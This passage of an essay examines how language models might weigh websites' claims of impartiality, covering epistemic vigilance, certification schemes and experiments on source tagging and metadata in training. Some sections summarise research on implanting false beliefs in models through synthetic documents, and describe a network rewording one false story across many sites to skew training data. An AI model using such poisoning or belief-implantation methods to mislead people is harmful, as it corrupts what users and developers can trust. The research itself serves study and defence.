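A real model would also weigh the claim alongside many other signs, which makes it harder to find a rule that resists gaming. Hardt and colleagues proved that, for general cost functions, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve, is hard to find. These are worst-case results, and the Apontador experiment shows that useful rules can still exist for a particular problem.

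The penalty would also become less fair as publishers adapt. A publisher with something to hide can delete its claim once it learns that the claim is hurting it, but a broadcaster whose charter requires impartiality can't disown that duty. The penalty would then still apply to the broadcaster but no longer to the sites it was meant for.

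## The case for crediting only what can be checked

The third answer is to credit only what outsiders can check. Its appeal is that a publisher can easily add or delete the word "unbiased" but will find it harder to change who funds it. The argument for this answer starts with how people manage to learn from one another when some speakers lie.

### Vigilance and trust

Sperber and colleagues argue that people have a set of mental mechanisms for judging whether a speaker and a message deserve belief, which they call epistemic vigilance. Listeners want true and relevant information, but speakers want to affect the listener, and a falsehood sometimes does that better than the truth. People still rely on communication constantly, which suggests that listeners adjust their trust well enough for both sides to gain on average.

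On this view, vigilance makes trust possible. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. People walk among strangers without hesitation, but they keep track of where others are heading and pay more attention when somebody looks careless or aggressive.

Judging a source means judging its competence and honesty, and both depend on the situation. For example, someone may be a good guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Adjusting trust this finely takes effort, so people often fall back on a general impression, which they form very fast. In one experiment, people who saw a face for a tenth of a second judged its trustworthiness much as people with unlimited time did, though this doesn't show that either group was right. An impartiality claim invites the same kind of general impression, since it covers every topic on the site.

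Vigilance towards content means checking a message against one's existing beliefs. If the two conflict, the listener can reject the message, give up the old belief or lower their opinion of the source. A speaker who expects this check can offer an argument, which the listener can assess without trusting the speaker. A web page that links to its data similarly gives readers something they can check.

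Reputation also helps, but it is less reliable in large groups. In a small group, many people have seen a person's conduct at first hand and can compare what they have seen. In a larger one, people pass on reputations they can't assess, so a reputation may rest on little more than repetition. Sperber and colleagues see more promise in institutions that evaluate people's competence, certify it publicly and punish false claims of certification, as happens with doctors and accountants.

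Mercier, one of the paper's authors, later developed the theory in the book *Not Born Yesterday*. He calls the mechanisms "open vigilance" because they have to let good messages in as well as keep harmful ones out. A reader who disbelieved every site's description of itself would avoid being fooled but would miss true and useful facts, such as who owns the site. Mercier also argues that mass persuasion mostly fails. The reviewer in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees that people are less gullible than commonly thought, but is much less convinced that vigilance makes deception rare and unsuccessful.

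### Michaelian's reply

In *The Evolution of Testimony*, Michaelian accepts that people are somewhat vigilant but thinks this does little to keep communication reliable. His main evidence is that people are bad at detecting lies. They correctly distinguish lies from truths about 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They also look for the wrong signs. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away. Of 46 studies that tested this, 35 found no relationship, five found that liars look away more often and six found that truth-tellers do. Neither training nor experience, such as police work, appears to help much.

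Michaelian adopts an explanation of lie detection from the communication researcher Timothy Levine. If nearly every student scores about 55 on a true-or-false exam with 100 questions, each may have learned a tenth of the material and guessed the rest. Or ten questions may have been so easy that everyone got them right, and the other 90 so hard that everyone guessed. Lie detection looks more like the second exam, because listeners differ little in skill while speakers differ a lot in how honest they seem. A few people lie so badly that almost anyone can tell, and most others give nothing away.

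He also doubts the evidence from children. Sperber and colleagues cite experiments in which young children prefer honest and competent informants. But the researchers told the children that a puppet was mean or a liar, or let them watch it make mistakes. The results show that children can use a track record when they have one, but not that they can spot a liar without one.

If listeners can't detect lies, something else must keep most speech honest. Michaelian argues that lying has enough disadvantages for the speaker to do this. A liar who is found out loses reputation, and most people have absorbed a rule against lying and feel bad when they break it. He puts the most stress on the mental effort of inventing a coherent story, suppressing the truth and watching how the listener is taking it. For the loss of reputation, he draws on a model of signaling that requires listeners to be able to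 verify statements fairly easily and speakers to suffer when a false one comes to light. Listeners can verify a statement later, through physical evidence or other people's reports.

Sperber replied in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013) that speakers' honesty results largely from hearers' vigilance. The dispute is partly about the word "vigilance", which Michaelian uses only for catching a lie as someone tells it, treating later discovery as ordinary attention to evidence. A lie can damage a reputation only if somebody notices that evidence and acts on it, so the two positions are close on that point. They differ more on the guilt and mental effort of lying, which could discourage lies even if nobody ever checked.

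When a site describes itself as trustworthy, the two accounts lead to much the same advice. Sperber and colleagues point out that unreliable informants typically present themselves as benevolent and competent, so a reader learns little when a site does the same. The reader should look at the site's interests, its record and whether its articles fit with other evidence. On Michaelian's account, the reader should ask what the publisher would stand to lose if the statement were false.

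A website usually risks very little by falsely claiming to be impartial, because the deterrents to lying that Michaelian relies on in conversation are much weaker online. Nobody has to keep a story straight to paste in the words "without political bias", and an owner whose software writes the page may never think about the sentence. Readers also can't see whether the person making the claim is nervous. The remaining deterrent is damage to the site's reputation, which depends on whether anyone can show the statement to be false.

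### When a false statement stops paying

A simple calculation shows when that cost is large enough. For a publisher considering a false statement:

expected payoff = gain from being believed − (chance of exposure × cost of exposure)

If being believed is worth 10 and exposure costs 50, the payoff is 10 − 50 × the chance of exposure. At a 10% chance, the lie earns 5 on average. At 20% it breaks even, and at 30% it loses 5. In general, a false statement stops paying once the chance of exposure exceeds the gain divided by the cost. (This assumes that an exposed publisher keeps the 10 it has already gained. If it loses that too, the threshold falls to about 17%.)

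Honest publishers must still gain from making the statement, even though critics sometimes accuse them falsely. If a false accusation also loses them 50, they gain on average only if the chance of one is below 20%. The statement therefore separates honest publishers from dishonest ones if more than 20% of false statements are exposed and fewer than 20% of true ones attract a damaging accusation.

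Boilerplate fails this test because no particular event would prove it false. Raising the penalty for exposure from 50 to 5,000 makes no difference if the chance of exposure is zero. Accusations of bias don't prove the boilerplate false, since careful outlets attract them too. If a site names its funder, however, tax filings or a former employee can contradict it. A corrections log can also be checked, because a reader who reports a clear error can see whether it appears there.

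Not every reader has to check. If each person who looks into a false statement has a 2% chance of finding that it is false, there is about a 21% chance that at least one of 12 people working independently will do so, which is just enough to deter the lie in this example. A language model can benefit from their work without checking the statement itself. But if everyone relied on someone else to check, the chance of exposure would fall and lying would be worthwhile again.

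Publishers also differ greatly in how much they lose when a lie is exposed. A news agency that has relied on its reputation for decades might lose much of its business. The owner of a month-old site can abandon it and open another, so they might lose only 5. A lie that gains them 10 then still leaves them 5 ahead, even if exposure is certain. A specific statement on such a site therefore deserves little credit until somebody has checked it, however easy the check would be.

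The calculation also covers only whether the statement is true, not whether the site is reliable. If an energy news site truthfully names an oil company as its main funder, readers learn something useful, but it may be a reason to trust the site's energy coverage less. Crediting the statement means believing it and drawing the right conclusion from it, even if that counts against the site.

### When silence is telling

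A publisher's silence about a checkable fact can be informative. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued this about sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it.

Suppose five energy news sites get 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their income from outside the energy industry. Each can publish accounts that prove its figure, and readers trust a site in proportion to that figure. If no site publishes, readers assume the average, 60%, for all of them. The sites at 80% and 100% gain by publishing, so they do. The average among the remaining sites is then 40%, so the site at 60% gains by publishing too. That lowers the average to 30%, and the site at 40% publishes. Only the site at 20% has no reason to publish, and readers can work out its figure because it hasn't.

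The result holds only under strong conditions. Publishers must be unable to fake the accounts. Readers must know that a site has a figure even when it doesn't report one, agree on which figures are good, and notice when a figure is missing. A language model can't notice the omission if it sees only one article.

Publishing must also cost almost nothing. If it costs each site the equivalent of 25 points of trust, the sites at 100% and 80% still publish, but the site at 60% stays silent because it would gain only 20. Readers then give it a trust of 40, the same as the sites at 20% and 40%. A model would be wrong to assume the worst from its silence.

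Some honest publishers also have good reasons to withhold information. The Journalism Trust Initiative, a certification scheme for news outlets, doesn't require them to disclose anything that would endanger their staff or sources, according to its *FAQ*. A newsroom under a hostile government may hide its funders for safety, and a front group would give the same reason for hiding its own.

### Audited codes and certificates

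Most readers won't look up tax forms, so several organizations do some of the checking for them. The International Fact-Checking Network, in *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, sets 31 criteria for organizations that publish fact checks. The survey for its *2026 State of Fact Checkers* drew answers from 141 organizations, or 77.5% of the network's signatories, which implies about 182 signatories in all.

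The code turns "nonpartisan" into statements that an outsider can test, at least in part. A signatory can't support a party or candidate, and it must publish how it chooses which claims to check. If it is an independent organization, it must name every source that provides 5% or more of its income. It must also have a corrections policy and follow it. Finally, it can't concentrate "unduly" on one side. That rule addresses slant in the choice of subjects, as in Metric Media's network, but an assessor needs judgment to apply it, because a fair fact-checker will publish more articles about one party's politicians if they make more false statements.

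The network's outside assessors are journalism professors, researchers and media consultants. Its advisory board reviews their assessments, although the board's independent members don't vote on applications. Signatories have to tell readers that they can report violations to the network, which makes violations more likely to be exposed. Anyone can copy the network's badge, but readers can check it in a minute against the full list of signatories the network publishes. The network warns that an organization missing from the list isn't a signatory, even if it shows the badge.

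The Journalism Trust Initiative has a standard for news outlets of every kind. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, started the initiative, and about 130 experts wrote the standard in 2019. An outlet answers a questionnaire based on 130 criteria, including ownership, income, corrections and editorial independence, and can publish its answers as a "transparency report". It can then hire an accredited audit firm to check the answers. A certificate lasts two years, with a further audit during that time.

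These stages differ greatly as evidence. The Journalism Trust Initiative counts more than 2,600 outlets in 135 countries as users, but only about 900 have published a report, and the audit is optional. In Ukraine, by one of its earlier counts, more than 100 outlets had joined, 67 had published reports and 12 had certificates. An outlet must answer the mandatory questions before publishing a report, but no answer prevents publication. A site that advertises its "participation" may therefore have offered only its own claims, though these are at least specific and public, so someone could later find them to be false.

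Even the full audit doesn't test whether articles are true. It examines how the newsroom works, on the assumption that transparent and responsible practices are more likely to produce reliable journalism. That is plausible, but no published study appears to compare the accuracy of certified and uncertified news outlets. For a model weighing sources, such a study would only need to show that accurate outlets are more likely to get certified, not that certification improves them.

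### What happened to privacy seals

The closest evidence is mixed and comes from an older kind of certificate, seals that told visitors a site would handle their personal data properly. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared about half a million popular sites using automated tests by SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. The tests looked for junk mail, spyware and similar problems, so they measure how safe a site is, not whether what it publishes is true.

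| Seal | Certified sites | Untrustworthy among certified sites | Untrustworthy among other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

The figures give a likelihood ratio of about 0.45 for the TRUSTe seal, which makes it a warning sign, and about 2.4 for the BBBOnLine seal. The second ratio is based on only three untrustworthy sites, and the difference isn't statistically significant.

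Edelman attributes the finding to how easily sites could get TRUSTe's seal. TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' self-assessments, and untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal. It received 3,416 complaints from 2003 onward and concluded that none required a site to change anything. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints, but it had issued only 631 certificates and later closed the program to new applicants. When an early version of the study appeared, TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, replying that 12% of applicants failed and every successful one had to make changes first. Neither fact shows that the sites that passed were safer than the rest.

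Readers should eventually learn to ignore a worthless seal, and sites should then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that this can take a long time if people judge a seal by the sites that held it in the past. None of the 61 sites that TRUSTe had certified by July 1998 were untrustworthy by his measure, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 certified sites in January 2006. These figures assume that sites that were untrustworthy when he tested them had always been so. A language model could be similarly slow to discount a seal whose standards have slipped if its training text contains years of old praise for it.

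Certifiers also make promises that outsiders need to check. The FTC (2015), the US consumer protection regulator, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, according to the law firm Hunton. That is less than $200 per skipped check, and Edelman reports that TRUSTe charged sites up to $7,999 a year. The payment alone would hardly have deterred TRUSTe, though the settlement also hurt its reputation and imposed new reporting duties.

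The Journalism Trust Initiative has better protection against this. Its auditors are separate firms that must be accredited, and they return while the certificate is still valid. But outlets choose and pay their auditor, as sites paid TRUSTe, so a strict auditor risks losing customers. NewsGuard avoids this problem by taking no fees from the sites it rates. Under the Initiative's certificates, complaints also go to the outlet first and only then to the auditor.

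The rewards for certification are also growing. Some donors consider certification when choosing which outlets to fund, and the Journalism Trust Initiative says that under the European Media Freedom Act, large platforms must warn certified outlets before removing their content. If such benefits raised the gain from a false statement from 10 to 20, the chance of exposure needed to deter it would rise from 20% to 40%. Audits would have to become stricter to keep the certificate as informative as before.

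### Forged details and small sites

A dishonest publisher can fake specific details as easily as it can claim to be unbiased. It can invent a funder, generate photographs and biographies of reporters who don't exist, or fill a corrections log with trivial misprints. If models credited details merely for being specific, dishonest publishers would fake more of them.

This is a strong objection to rewarding pages that look transparent. It is weaker against crediting details that somebody has checked, because investigators can expose a forged detail. KPBS, for example, could look into the foundation that Metric Media named, but it could not have investigated the phrase "without political bias" in the same way. A model with search tools should look up a certificate on the certifier's list and a funder in a public register, and ignore what the page itself says about either. If it can't look them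 up, it should credit a detail only as far as is justified by how likely that kind of publisher usually is to be exposed for forging it and how much exposure would hurt it. For an unknown site, that may mean almost no credit.

Checking also does little against details that are true but unhelpful. A funder can hide its identity by giving through a foundation with a bland name, and the fact-checkers' code allows a signatory not to name a donor who provides 4% of its income.

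The other objection is that small honest sites can't afford audits. The Journalism Trust Initiative says the cost depends largely on the size of the outlet, and the Alliance for Audited Media, a nonprofit that carries out these audits in the United States, scales its prices accordingly. Grants are also available. But while the questionnaire takes a couple of hours, gathering the evidence behind the answers often takes days or weeks, which is a lot for someone who runs a local news site alone. The fact-checking network admits only legally registered organizations, so an individual who checks claims as a hobby can't join.

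A certificate can be strong evidence that a site is reliable even when the lack of one is only weak evidence that it isn't. In another invented set of 1,000 sites, 600 are reliable and 400 are not. Audits have certified 50 of the reliable sites and 2 of the unreliable ones. A certified site is then 96% likely to be reliable. An uncertified site is 58% likely to be reliable, only slightly below the 60% for all sites, because so few reliable sites have a certificate. A model that used these numbers would hardly penalize the small site for lacking one.

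The small site would be worse off if it also left out facts that are easy to state. Almost any publisher can name its owner, and most have no safety reason to hide the name. If 95% of the reliable sites and 60% of the unreliable ones truthfully named their owners, only 30 of the 190 sites that named nobody would be reliable, or 16%. Not naming an owner would then be a much worse sign than not having an audit.

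## The case for letting training find the right weight

A developer would have to write and maintain a rule to ignore the claim, penalize it or credit only what outsiders can check. The fourth answer is that no rule is necessary, because a model that learns to predict text also learns which signs go with useful documents. The model will come to rely more on sites that call themselves unbiased if the rest of the training data tends to support them, and less if it tends to contradict them.

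Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text accurately. A model predicts a passage about Cleopatra better if it has already stored facts about her from other documents that agree with the passage. A Wikipedia article helps with many kinds of later text, while a post on the message board 4chan rarely does. A model that could recognize Wikipedia articles by some surface sign, and store more of their content, would therefore make fewer errors.

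Training could also produce distinctions that are hard to put into a rule. A flat penalty for impartiality claims would penalize the BBC as well as front groups. A trained model could in principle give "freedom from bias" on a Reuters page a different weight from "without political bias" on a network of a thousand local news sites. It could also give that network more weight on gas prices than on elections.

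### Learning which tag to rely on

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training can produce such a preference. They took Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and fine-tuned it, or continued its training, on a small, specialized set of documents about 4,000 famous people. Most of the people were referred to by aliases. Some documents were definitions that linked an alias to a person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Others contained a question about an alias and its answer, such as what xyz did (she was a queen).

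Each definition also carried one of two tags, called here the blue tag and the red tag. The tags were random strings of six characters, so they had no meaning to the model before training. In the first stage of training, definitions with the blue tag were always right, meaning the answers about the alias fitted the person named in the definition. Definitions with the red tag were always wrong. For example, one might define an alias as Socrates while the answers described somebody who had lived in the UK. The definitions and the answers were in separate documents, so the model could learn which tag was reliable only by connecting one document with another.

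In the second stage, the model trained on correct definitions of new aliases, some with the blue tag and some with the red, but not on questions about them. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, and it learned to predict the wording of both sets of definitions equally well. But when the researchers asked about the new aliases, it answered more accurately about those with the blue tag, because it had learned more from the definitions that looked reliable.

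Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. It is meta-learning because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second, and implicit because nobody designed the training to do this. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets it as the model inferring a source's reliability to explain its other training data.

The effect was statistically clear but small. The model also absorbed some of the wrong definitions in the first stage, even though this slightly worsened its answers. The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with size. This is encouraging for the fourth answer, since today's leading models are far larger. The growth may be partly because larger models already know more about the famous people. The effect also appeared in other language models and a small image classifier, so it doesn't seem specific to Pythia.

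When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a third tag, which it had never seen before, than on those with the blue tag. They couldn't explain this, and the blue tag did better when they combined the two stages. The model may have mainly learned to discount the red tag. If so, training might be better at teaching a model to trust sources less for bad signs than to trust them more for good ones, but a single unexplained result is weak evidence.

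### When the tag is only partly reliable

Real signs of reliability are never perfect, so the researchers also varied how well the tags matched the facts. They set the share of blue-tag definitions that were right, and made the same share of red-tag definitions wrong. If the two tags are equally common, this share fixes the blue tag's likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share ÷ (1 − share)

At a share of 0.5, the ratio is 1 and the tag predicts nothing. The model learned in training to ignore the tags, without anyone writing that rule, and it absorbed definitions more when they fitted the answers. This matches what Bayes' rule prescribes.

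The gap between the tags widened as the share rose. At a share of 0.95, where the ratio is 19, the model was more likely to repeat a wrong definition with the blue tag than a right one with the red tag when asked who an alias was. It did so even though it had trained on answers that contradicted the wrong definition and supported the right one.

A ratio of 19 is a good reason to believe a blue-tag definition when there is no other evidence, but a poor reason to keep believing it against direct evidence. Similarly, a model might repeat a respected newspaper's rare mistake because the paper is nearly always right, even after training on several documents that correct it. So training can correctly find whether a sign should raise or lower trust and still give it too much weight.

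### How far the tags resemble boilerplate

A tag is like boilerplate in that a reader can learn how informative either is only by seeing what content it appears with. In the first set of invented sites, the impartiality claim had a ratio of 1.25, which corresponds to a share of about 0.56, close to the point where the model ignored the tags. When one owner flooded that set with unreliable sites, the ratio fell to 0.6, which corresponds to a share of about 0.38. If training on real text worked as it did in this experiment, a model would give the claim little weight in the first case and count it slightly against the source in the second.

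But the tag sat inside every definition, whereas an impartiality claim is usually on a separate "About" page. In the experiment, the effect disappeared from the direct question about names when the alias came after the person's name instead of before it. A model this sensitive to word order seems unlikely to carry a claim from one page to thousands of others. The publisher's name, web address or house style would make a better tag, because these can appear with every article.

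The experiment also supplied several answers that tested each definition. Much of what a local news site publishes can't be tested this way. One county's rejection rate for absentee ballots may appear in only one article in the training data, so the model has nothing to compare it with. The model would have to learn how reliable the site is from its coverage of other topics, where the site may be more accurate.

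The most serious problem is that training rewards agreement between documents, whether or not they are true. Suppose the owner of a network of 950 sites uses software to publish a differently worded version of one false story on each site, and 50 independent outlets contradict it. About 95% of the other coverage would agree with any one of the network's versions, while only about 5% would agree with any one of the independent reports. A model that learned from this story alone would treat the network's name as a sign of reliability and the independent outlets' names as warning signs. Developers usually remove near-identical documents from their training data, but that may not catch stories that software has reworded. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly worry that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model because so much text appears to support them.

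It would also be hard to undo what a model had learned from a source. One possible explanation of the effect is that the first stage changes the model so that an adjustment that helps it predict a blue-tag definition also helps it answer questions about that alias. The researchers found that the adjustments for definitions and answers did point in more similar directions when the tag was blue. Another possibility is that the model stores the two sets of definitions differently and learns to look up only one of them. But a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity couldn't identify which tag an alias had come with, at least in the standard word order, so the model probably doesn't use the tag when it answers. If a publisher's fraud came to light after training, such a model might be unable to pick out the facts it had learned from that publisher.

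### A marker for useful text

A label can also help a model use its limited capacity for text worth storing. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on invented biographies, which gave each person's birth date, university, employer and a few other details. They then estimated how much of this information the models had stored.

In one experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, an eighth of the training text was useful biographies, covering a limited set of people who each appeared 100 times. The rest was junk: biographies from a pool of 100 million people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to memorize. The junk reduced the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of up to 20. Adding one special marker at the start of every useful biography shrank the loss to a factor of 2. When each person in the useful biographies appeared 300 times, the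 model with the marker stored as much as one trained on 100 appearances without junk, while the model without the marker stored only a third as much.

The training data did not explain what the marker meant. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that developers could add each training document's domain name, such as wikipedia.org, to its text, and that models would automatically learn which domains are rich in knowledge.

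This supports the fourth answer only in part, because all the biographies were invented, including the useful ones. The useful ones differed from the junk only in appearing often enough to learn. The marker therefore helped the model identify text worth memorizing, which need not be true. A network of websites that repeated the same falsehoods across many articles would easily count as useful by this standard.

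Junk data did no damage when it was highly repetitive, such as when it covered only 1,000 people. So boilerplate probably takes up little of a model's capacity, however many sites copy it.

### Web addresses and quality scores

Several groups have since tried labels on real web text. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) matched an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. The model trained with domain names averaged 56.7 on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text.

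When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random string, the average score was again 56.7. Evidently the meaning of the names didn't matter, only which documents shared one. This fits the experiment with random tags, and it suggests that the literal meaning of "unbiased" would matter little in a training label. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to favor documents from useful sources, or that it may only organize the text better, without learning anything about the quality of each source. Only the first would help a model weigh sources, and the test scores can't show which is right.

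Domain names affected how the model answered. It got 60.9% right on a test of common sense when the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, came before each question, compared with 53.6% with a 4chan address and 54.7% with no address. Gao and colleagues also made up addresses to suit each of their ten tests, such as factquizmaster.com, and the average score rose by half a point. A model that has learned to respond to domain names can therefore also respond to one invented for the purpose.

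The gains depend on how the model is tested, and possibly on the data. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained a model of similar size with full web addresses as labels. When each test question came with five worked examples, the model did as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinarily trained model did after 100 billion. Without the examples, the labels made almost no difference. The researchers also tried Gao and colleagues' method and couldn't reproduce its benefit, possibly because they used different data and a different test suite.

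In the same study, a quality score from an automatic classifier did not help as a label. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that the problem was rounding. The scores rated how educational a page was, and rounding left only three levels. Scores kept to one decimal place sped up training about as much as web addresses did. The table gives the average over nine tests after 100 billion tokens.

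| Label in front of each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score, one decimal place | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 |

An impartiality claim is even coarser than a three-level score, since a page either has it or doesn't. The marker in the biography experiment was just as coarse and still helped a great deal, but it separated useful text from junk perfectly, whereas the three-level score sorted pages that had all already passed a quality cutoff. A coarse label seems to need a very strong connection with usefulness, which impartiality claims lack because they are boilerplate on both good and bad sites.

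The benefits of different labels don't simply add up, either. A model trained with both the web address and the fine-grained score learned faster at first, but ended up no better than one trained without labels. So even if an impartiality claim were somewhat informative, giving it to the model along with the web address might not help.

### When labels do harm

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found that labels can make a model much worse at some tasks. They generated artificial texts, each following one of 32 combinations of grammatical rules. Five choices between two options determined the combination, and a label could reveal some or all of those choices. Half of the training texts carried labels, and the other half had blanks in their place. The researchers then gave each model the opening of a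 text without labels and checked whether the model could finish it grammatically.

| Choices revealed by labels in training | Opening of 5 symbols | Opening of 10 symbols | Opening of 25 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% |

A model that trained without labels had to work out the rules from the text, and it could do so from five symbols. Models that trained with detailed labels could often get the rules from the label during training. They were worse at inferring the rules from a short opening, and recovered only when the opening was longer.

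Artificial grammars are very different from news articles, but the study by Gao and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they kept domain names in the training data until the end, the model's average score when tested without names fell to 50.3, well below that of ordinary training. The risk in weighing sources is that a model comes to depend on publishers' names and gets worse at judging an unattributed paragraph by its content. Leaving the names out for the last part of training seems to limit the damage, at least on general tests.

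### Documents that carry a warning

If training reliably found the right weight for a source's description of itself, it should do so most easily for a document that openly states that it is false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Believe It or Not* with Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta. They wrote false facts of varying plausibility, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air and, much less plausibly, that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each fact, another model generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They counted the model as believing the fact if it answered as though the fact were true, and also checked whether it used the fact in related tasks and stood by it when challenged, which it often did.

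The researchers then repeated the training with a warning at the top of every document. The short version said that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified which parts were untrue. Both weakened the model's belief in the most glaring falsehoods but had little or no effect on its belief in the more plausible ones. The model could understand the warnings, because it easily recognized that the documents were false when asked whether they were trustworthy. A more conspicuous warning, which called each document a fake from "Makebelievistan", worked no better.

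Signs of credibility also made little difference. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents in three versions, in which the people and institutions were real and well known, fictional but believable, or absent. The model believed the false facts about equally in all three. It believed them more strongly when the documents stated them directly and agreed with one another.

This result weakens the case for the fourth answer. If a model absorbs plausible falsehoods from pages labeled as false, we should hardly expect it to absorb less from a slanted page labeled as unbiased. The result does at least suggest that an impartiality claim wouldn't make a model much more likely to absorb a page's claims during training. Larger models don't seem to be more resistant, since in a comparison without warnings they learned the false facts at least as firmly as smaller ones.

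### Why tags and warnings differ

A meaningless string can change what a model absorbs when a plain warning can't, probably because the rest of the training text differed in the two cases. In the first stage of the tag experiment, storing a red-tag definition made a model's predictions about the answers worse, so training pushed the model to treat that tag differently. None of the 40,000 documents about Roman concrete contradicted the false fact, and storing it helped a model predict the next document. The warning at the top didn't change that, because the model could learn to predict the warning separately.

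On this account, a label influences a model mostly through its consequences in training, not its literal meaning. A smaller test by Krasheninnikov and colleagues is consistent with this. They skipped the first stage and used tags the model already understood, "is" and "is not". The model learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked who an alias referred to, but not when asked about facts such as where the person had lived.

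The comparison isn't clean, because the two experiments also differed in their models, their facts and the amount of text about each fact. A learned tag might also fail against 40,000 documents that all agree. A better experiment would first train a model on many facts where other documents confirmed the warnings, then test whether a warning kept the model from learning a new falsehood.

Slocum and colleagues did find one instruction that worked. They turned the documents into chats and began each by telling the model that the facts were false but it had to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer believed the facts. They suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a role rather than what it says when it answers truthfully. The same instruction was less effective when placed before ordinary documents, which make up most of the text in pretraining.

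A follow-up from November 2026, Sutradhar and Roger's *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, shows how much training a label may need. They wanted a model to accept any statement placed inside a special "facts" tag in its instructions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on documents that each followed such a tag and took its statement for granted. They then tested the model on tagged false statements it hadn't seen, and counted an answer only if it acted on the statement without mentioning the tag as its source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time. The figure rose to 65% after training on 100 different facts and to 86% after 10,000.

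The word "facts" had little effect on the model until it had seen many examples of what followed the word. The training data also included documents about true facts, so that the tag wouldn't become a sign of falsehood. The 86% figure probably overstates how deeply the model believed the new statements. They came from the same generator as the training statements, and the model gave them up more easily when challenged than facts it had trained on directly.

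Telling a model in the prompt how reliable a source is doesn't guarantee that it will respond correctly either. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports that two models moved substantially towards a predictor's answer even when the prompt described the predictor as right 0% of the time.

A developer could strengthen a label's effect on a model by training it on many documents from sources of known reliability, labeled accordingly. But somebody would first have to find out which sources are reliable, and developers would hope to avoid that work by letting training find the right weight.

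## Does self-description separate reliable sites from unreliable ones?

Whether a model should ignore or penalize an impartiality claim depends mostly on how often reliable and unreliable sites each make one. Nobody appears to have published those rates. In the closest studies, researchers have either watched people decide whether to trust an unfamiliar site or scored thousands of news sites for quality.

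### How fact checkers use an "About" page

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) asked 45 people to evaluate live websites while thinking aloud. Ten were historians with doctorates, 10 were professional fact checkers and 25 were first-year undergraduates at Stanford. They could click on anything and search the web, but had five or ten minutes for each task.

In one task, participants compared two articles about bullying in schools. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body in its field, which has 64,000 members. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, which has an estimated 200 to 500 members and split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. On its "About Us" page, the College promises policy "based upon the best available research". Participants got 2 points for an accurate and specific description of each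 organization, 1 for a vague one and 0 for a wrong one.

| Group | Average score, College | Average score, Academy | Average time before leaving the College's first page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checkers | 2.0 | 2.0 | 32 seconds |
| Historians | 0.7 | 1.2 | 88 seconds |
| Students | 0.16 | 0.4 | 100 seconds |

The times exclude two historians and nine students who never left that page. Every fact checker judged the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians didn't clearly choose either one, and 15 of the 25 students chose the College.

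The fact checkers did better because they read laterally, leaving the site almost at once to see what other sources said about it. Most of the historians and students stayed and read the page closely. They liked the College's official-sounding name, its logo and the doctor's byline, and seven of the 10 historians commented on the references at the end of the article.

Some fact checkers went straight to the site's "About" page to find out what to search for. The College was also open on its site about some of its views. Its mission statement says that a married mother and father are the best setting for raising children, and its position statements cover abortion and corporal punishment. A reader who looked past the promise about research could have learned a good deal from these statements, because they commit the College to a position.

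### minimumwage.com

The site minimumwage.com was a harder case because it didn't name its real backer anywhere. Participants read an article there arguing that raising U.S. wages to Danish levels would increase food prices and reduce the number of jobs. The "About" page described the site as a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a nonprofit that "sponsors nonpartisan research which is conducted by independent economists at major universities." Berman and Company, a Washington public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both the site and the institute.

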